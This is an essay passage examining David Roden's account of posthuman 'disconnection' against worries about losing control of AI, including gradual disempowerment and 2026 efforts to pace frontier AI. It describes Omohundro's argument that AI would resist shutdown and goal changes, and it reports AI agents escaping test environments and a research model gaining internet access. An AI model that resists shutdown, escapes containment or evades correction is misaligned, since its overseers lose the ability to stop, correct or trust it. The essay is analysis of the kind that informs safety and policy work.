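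Limits still need enforcing, and they have drawbacks. Machines that repaired and copied themselves might be very useful in mines or in space, and the more useful they were, the harder it would be to get everyone to do without them. *The King of Weird Futures*, a review of *Posthuman Life* on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, warns that posthumans might emerge from military or corporate competition, where the most resources go. Competitors also have the strongest motives to break a ban. But if the danger is there, regulators have fewer places to watch than Roden's open-ended list of causes suggests. The review also complains that Roden gives little guidance on regulating existential risks, which could destroy the posthuman future along with the human one. The complaint is fair, because Roden considers banning everything uncertain and flagging particular technologies, but not setting rules about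 what any technology may be able to do.

### Recognising a disconnection

Such rules would work only if people could tell when something was becoming independent. By 2018 Roden doubted that looking for self-maintenance would be enough, even though his minimal agent maintains itself. He imagines a hyperplastic agent, which can alter its own structure as finely as it likes without losing the ability to do so. It need not keep any particular boundary or temperature, so it might not maintain itself in any sense familiar from biology.

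Roden also argues that observers who identify agents by their beliefs and desires would fail to recognise a hyperplastic agent. He assumes that mental states depend on physical ones but that nobody can infer either from the other. A hyperplastic agent could then never predict what it would believe or want after a change to its body, so it would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire. Roden grants that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, but he uses the case to argue that our concept of agency may be too parochial. He accepts that, as a result, his thesis provides no principled way of identifying disconnections "when and where they occur".

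This concession makes prevention look harder, since there might be no clear sign of a disconnection even after it has happened. But it is a bigger problem for Roden's case for making posthumans. In 2012 he expected people to be better placed to evaluate posthumans once some existed, but people can't learn much from a disconnection they can't detect. The concession also weakens his claim that no disconnection has happened so far. How much it matters in practice depends on how strange the first posthumans would be. A population of machines that mined its own metal and built its own power stations would be easy to notice.

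Roden also concludes that a "state politics" of disconnection is impossible, because a public decision about disconnection would need a settled answer to who gets to decide, and a disconnection could change that answer. This conclusion is too strong. Parliaments that lower the voting age also change who will take part in later decisions, and they do so with the voters they have. People deciding about posthumans would be in a similar position, on a much larger scale. They could still make a decision without claiming to speak for everyone it might bring into existence.

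## How the view compares with worries about losing control of AI

Some people who worry about losing control of AI fear that a particular system will escape correction by outwitting or evading the people who could stop it. Others think people could lose influence gradually, as firms, governments and armies come to rely on AI. Both groups assume that people have some control to lose. Roden claims that nobody ever controlled technical change as a whole, so on his view AI is a new product of a process that was already undirected. He still held this in *Nietzschean Hyperagents*, a chapter in a 2025 volume edited by Schussler, where he writes of "ramifying, uncontrollable technologies". One of his examples there is the interferometer, which physicists once used to look for the drift of the ether and engineers later built into laser guidance systems for aircraft and rockets.

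The fear of a runaway system is at least as old as the computer age. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what controlling a machine might mean, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He thought a machine could learn to beat its own designer at a game if the legal moves were knowable, there was a clear criterion for scoring them, and the machine could adjust its play to score higher. It would not need malice or consciousness. The essay describes Langdon Winner's account of technology as gloomier, because people can lose control without any machine outwitting them. They take up a technology to improve their lives and end up unable to do without it. Armed forces, for example, adopt computer networks to become more flexible. Fighting then speeds up until analysts advise handing more decisions to machines to keep pace.

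### Are machines already out of control?

Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, draws on Ellul to argue that the loss of control has already happened. Heystee calls something out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. Modern society fits this definition if Ellul is right that it pursues efficiency instead of ends that people have chosen. Heystee does not call technology "rogue", because a rogue machine would oppose people, whereas schools and workplaces train people to want what an efficient society offers.

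On this basis, Heystee thinks Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, are wrong to look for an identifiable machine that someone could confine or switch off, to assume that people can still choose how AI develops, and to place the danger in the future. Heystee doesn't dismiss the risk of a rogue superintelligence and defers to specialists on how likely it is. But Heystee fears that warnings about it will persuade people that they are in control for now.

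The argument depends on the part of Ellul's theory that Roden rejects. If technology has no overriding standard of its own, its lack of direction doesn't show that it works against human purposes. An undirected process might serve people well for a century and then serve them badly. Roden's position therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody directs technology.

Heystee's main example of why people can't choose only the good parts of a technology is also doubtful. Following Ellul, Heystee says that nuclear research had to produce the bomb before it could produce nuclear power. But Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb. The team was working for a weapons programme, but the war explains that better than any internal logic of the technology does.

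### Gradual disempowerment and self-augmentation

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any AI going rogue. At first this looks like Ellul's self-augmentation applied to AI. They observe that institutions serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles, competition will push institutions to adopt it. People then lose bargaining power, since a strike achieves little when the employer can manage without the strikers. Losing influence in one area also makes losses elsewhere more likely, as when companies use wealth from automation to influence the laws on it. Eventually people might be unable to recover their influence, even though nobody planned to take it.

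In self-augmentation, too, the process needs no planner and changes in one field force changes in others. The two accounts differ about what drives the process. For Ellul, techniques combine and create problems that require more technique. Kulveit and colleagues attribute it to competition, which explains why a firm would replace its staff even if its managers would rather keep them. Roden's version, in which people copy techniques into new settings, is compatible with competition but doesn't require it.

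Ellul thought human beings would always be necessary to technique, whereas gradual disempowerment begins when they no longer are. Until then, institutions can be responsive to people without anyone steering technology as a whole, much as a market responds to its customers without a director. So Roden can be right about the past while Kulveit and colleagues are right that people still have something important to lose. Their account also predicts a direction of change, away from human interests, while Roden's stripped-down theory cannot predict one.

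Gradual disempowerment could end in something much like a disconnection, but it would fit Roden's definition awkwardly because the Wide Human includes institutions and machines as well as people. If companies, power grids and data centres came to run without human help while people survived at the margins, it would be unclear whether the machines had left the Wide Human or had kept most of it and excluded the people.

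### AI's dependence on people

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct or stop it, which is different from a disconnection, where the system can carry on without them. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet far faster than he had intended. He couldn't stop it, but it still depended entirely on computers that other people owned and ran. Conversely, machines that mined an asteroid and repaired themselves might need nobody and still obey instructions sent by radio.

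Roden saw the AI of 2012 as dependent on people to build and maintain it and on human artefacts to power it. Its dependence on people to build it has since weakened considerably. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, so AI systems now do much of the work of making their successors. But models also need chips, which come from factories that depend on thousands of specialised suppliers and their staff. Agents can find and fix many software faults, but technicians still replace failed hardware. People also operate the power stations and grids that supply the electricity. Roden's point therefore still holds for the physical side of AI, but much less well for the software.

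AI agents have also escaped from their developers' test environments, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed (Reuters, December 2026). These were failures of control, but they did not make the agents independent in Roden's sense, because software that leaves one computer has to run on another, which people also maintain.

A system can depend on people in general without any particular person having power over it. An AI that could earn money might rent its own computing from a company that didn't know or care who the customer was. Such a system would have gained functional autonomy, since it would be exploiting its surroundings and making itself useful to others, but it would still belong to the Wide Human. A dangerous loss of control could therefore come long before a disconnection, and someone who watched only for independence from people would miss it.

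### Agents that rewrite themselves

Many forecasts about runaway AI rest on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to behave alike in some respects. A robot built only to win at chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win while it is off. It would also gather resources, and it would resist changes to its goal, because with a different goal it would play less chess. If Omohundro is right, people can predict some of what powerful AI systems will do without knowing much about how they work.

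Roden answered Omohundro in a 2013 essay, arguing that forecasts based on stable goals could fail if a "hyperplastic" agent, one that can rewrite itself at will, has no use for the concepts of belief and desire. His later paper *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* gives the fullest version of the argument and names Omohundro's work as the original inspiration for the hyperplastic agent. Suppose the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories. A person might need hours of therapy to be rid of them, while a hyperplastic agent could find the pathways that link the taste to the memories and cut them.

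A self-augmenting system would have difficulty planning changes to itself because it can't infer what it will believe or want afterwards. Roden takes the reason from Donald Davidson, who holds that we say what someone believes by making the best overall sense of that person, and that new evidence may always require us to revise our interpretation. Physics has nothing that corresponds to this, so no strict laws connect the mental description of an event with the physical one.

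People can describe themselves with rough generalisations because their basic structure stays much the same. Someone who believes that a shop is open can expect to keep believing it until she learns otherwise. A hyperplastic agent can't expect this, because its next change to itself might delete the belief regardless of the evidence. Roden concludes that it would need some other way of describing itself.

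This is less damaging to Omohundro than it looks. A machine's goal could be a formula in its program, and the machine could check that a rewrite had not changed the formula. Roden can reply that what the formula refers to depends on the rest of the system. If the rewrite changed how the robot represents a chess game, the same formula might make it pursue something else. But Roden also assumes that a hyperplastic agent will avoid changes that would kill it or take away its ability to rewrite itself. That amounts to self-protection, one of the most worrying drives on Omohundro's list. So people might predict that even a hyperplastic agent would resist being switched off, though they could not predict what else it would do.

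Actual systems are far from what Roden calls an ideal limit. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers according to how well it performs, and neither they nor the model can choose an arbitrary belief and remove it cleanly. An AI that writes training code for its successor also shapes it indirectly, rather than by precise edits. People also predict the behaviour of today's models fairly well by asking what the models are trying to do. A modest version of Roden's point does apply, because developers who retrain a model often can't tell from the changes to its numbers how its aims will have changed, and have to test it to find out.

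*Nietzschean Hyperagents* keeps the argument and defends it at more length. Roden now says explicitly that the agent, which he calls a hyperagent, would need an excellent model of its own workings. He also argues that two principles about agency conflict. The first, which Davidson assumed, is that an observer in favourable circumstances can tell what any agent believes and wants. The second, which seems plausible, is that an agent whose agency is improved is still an agent. If a hyperagent is unreadable, it isn't an agent by the first principle but is one by the second. Roden infers that the ordinary concept of agency is incoherent and can't set limits on what posthumans might be. One could instead reject one of the principles, and Davidson's is easier to reject because there is no obvious reason why humans should be able to read every agent.

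Roden thinks the strongest objection to the possibility of hyperagents is that the calculations would take too long. If an agent with 60 parts, each of which could go in any of 60 places, had to check every arrangement to find the ones it would survive, it would face more arrangements than there are atoms in the universe. He replies that people face a similar problem with their beliefs. They could not check every combination of a large stock of beliefs to find the most coherent one, yet they keep their beliefs fairly coherent, so they must use some other method. This shows that the objection isn't decisive, but people's shortcuts work partly because mistakes do little harm. Someone with a few contradictory beliefs can still function, whereas an agent that made one bad change to itself might not survive to correct it.

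Roden leaves another problem open in a footnote. If the agent's model of itself is one of the parts it has to model, it seems to need a model of the model, and so on without end. He suggests that the model might represent itself, or that it might stay separate from the parts the agent can alter. A separate model would give observers something stable to study, but the agent would no longer meet his earlier definition, which required it to be able to change any part of itself. The chapter makes hyperagents somewhat harder to dismiss as impossible, but it gives no reason to think AI is approaching hyperagency, so it changes little for anyone trying to forecast what AI systems will do.

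### Attempts to slow AI down in 2026

Roden published that chapter before the events of 2026 tested whether anyone could steer AI, so applying his argument to them requires inference. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. This fits Winner's idea of drift fairly well. People with as much power over AI as anyone were asking for help to slow it down, presumably because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

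Heystee wrote in 2023 that the social forces driving AI "do not listen" to calls for a pause. OpenAI has since paused twice. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI (November 2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are definite acts of control over identifiable machines, but the pauses were short and voluntary and bound only one company, and the September pause came after something had gone wrong. This matches the pattern in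 other technologies, where people do intervene to change the course of development, but mostly late.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait addresses self-augmentation more directly than anything else in the plan, because it would interrupt the process at the step where one technique produces another. It wouldn't stop the growth, but it would give people time to test each model before using it to build its successor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

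By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI that would each let the government block dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), none had become law, and most measures in one, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start. That is a long delay in a field where one company had to halt work twice within about six weeks.

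However, the lack of a law is only weak evidence for Roden, because legislators might still agree on one. The year's events also count against him, because they show how few organisations would have to cooperate to slow the most advanced AI. His argument that prevention is hopeless depends on disconnection having many unrelated possible causes. If the most likely cause is frontier AI, regulators can concentrate on a handful of companies and the data centres they use. They would have to do this in more than one country, since a US law alone wouldn't stop developers elsewhere.
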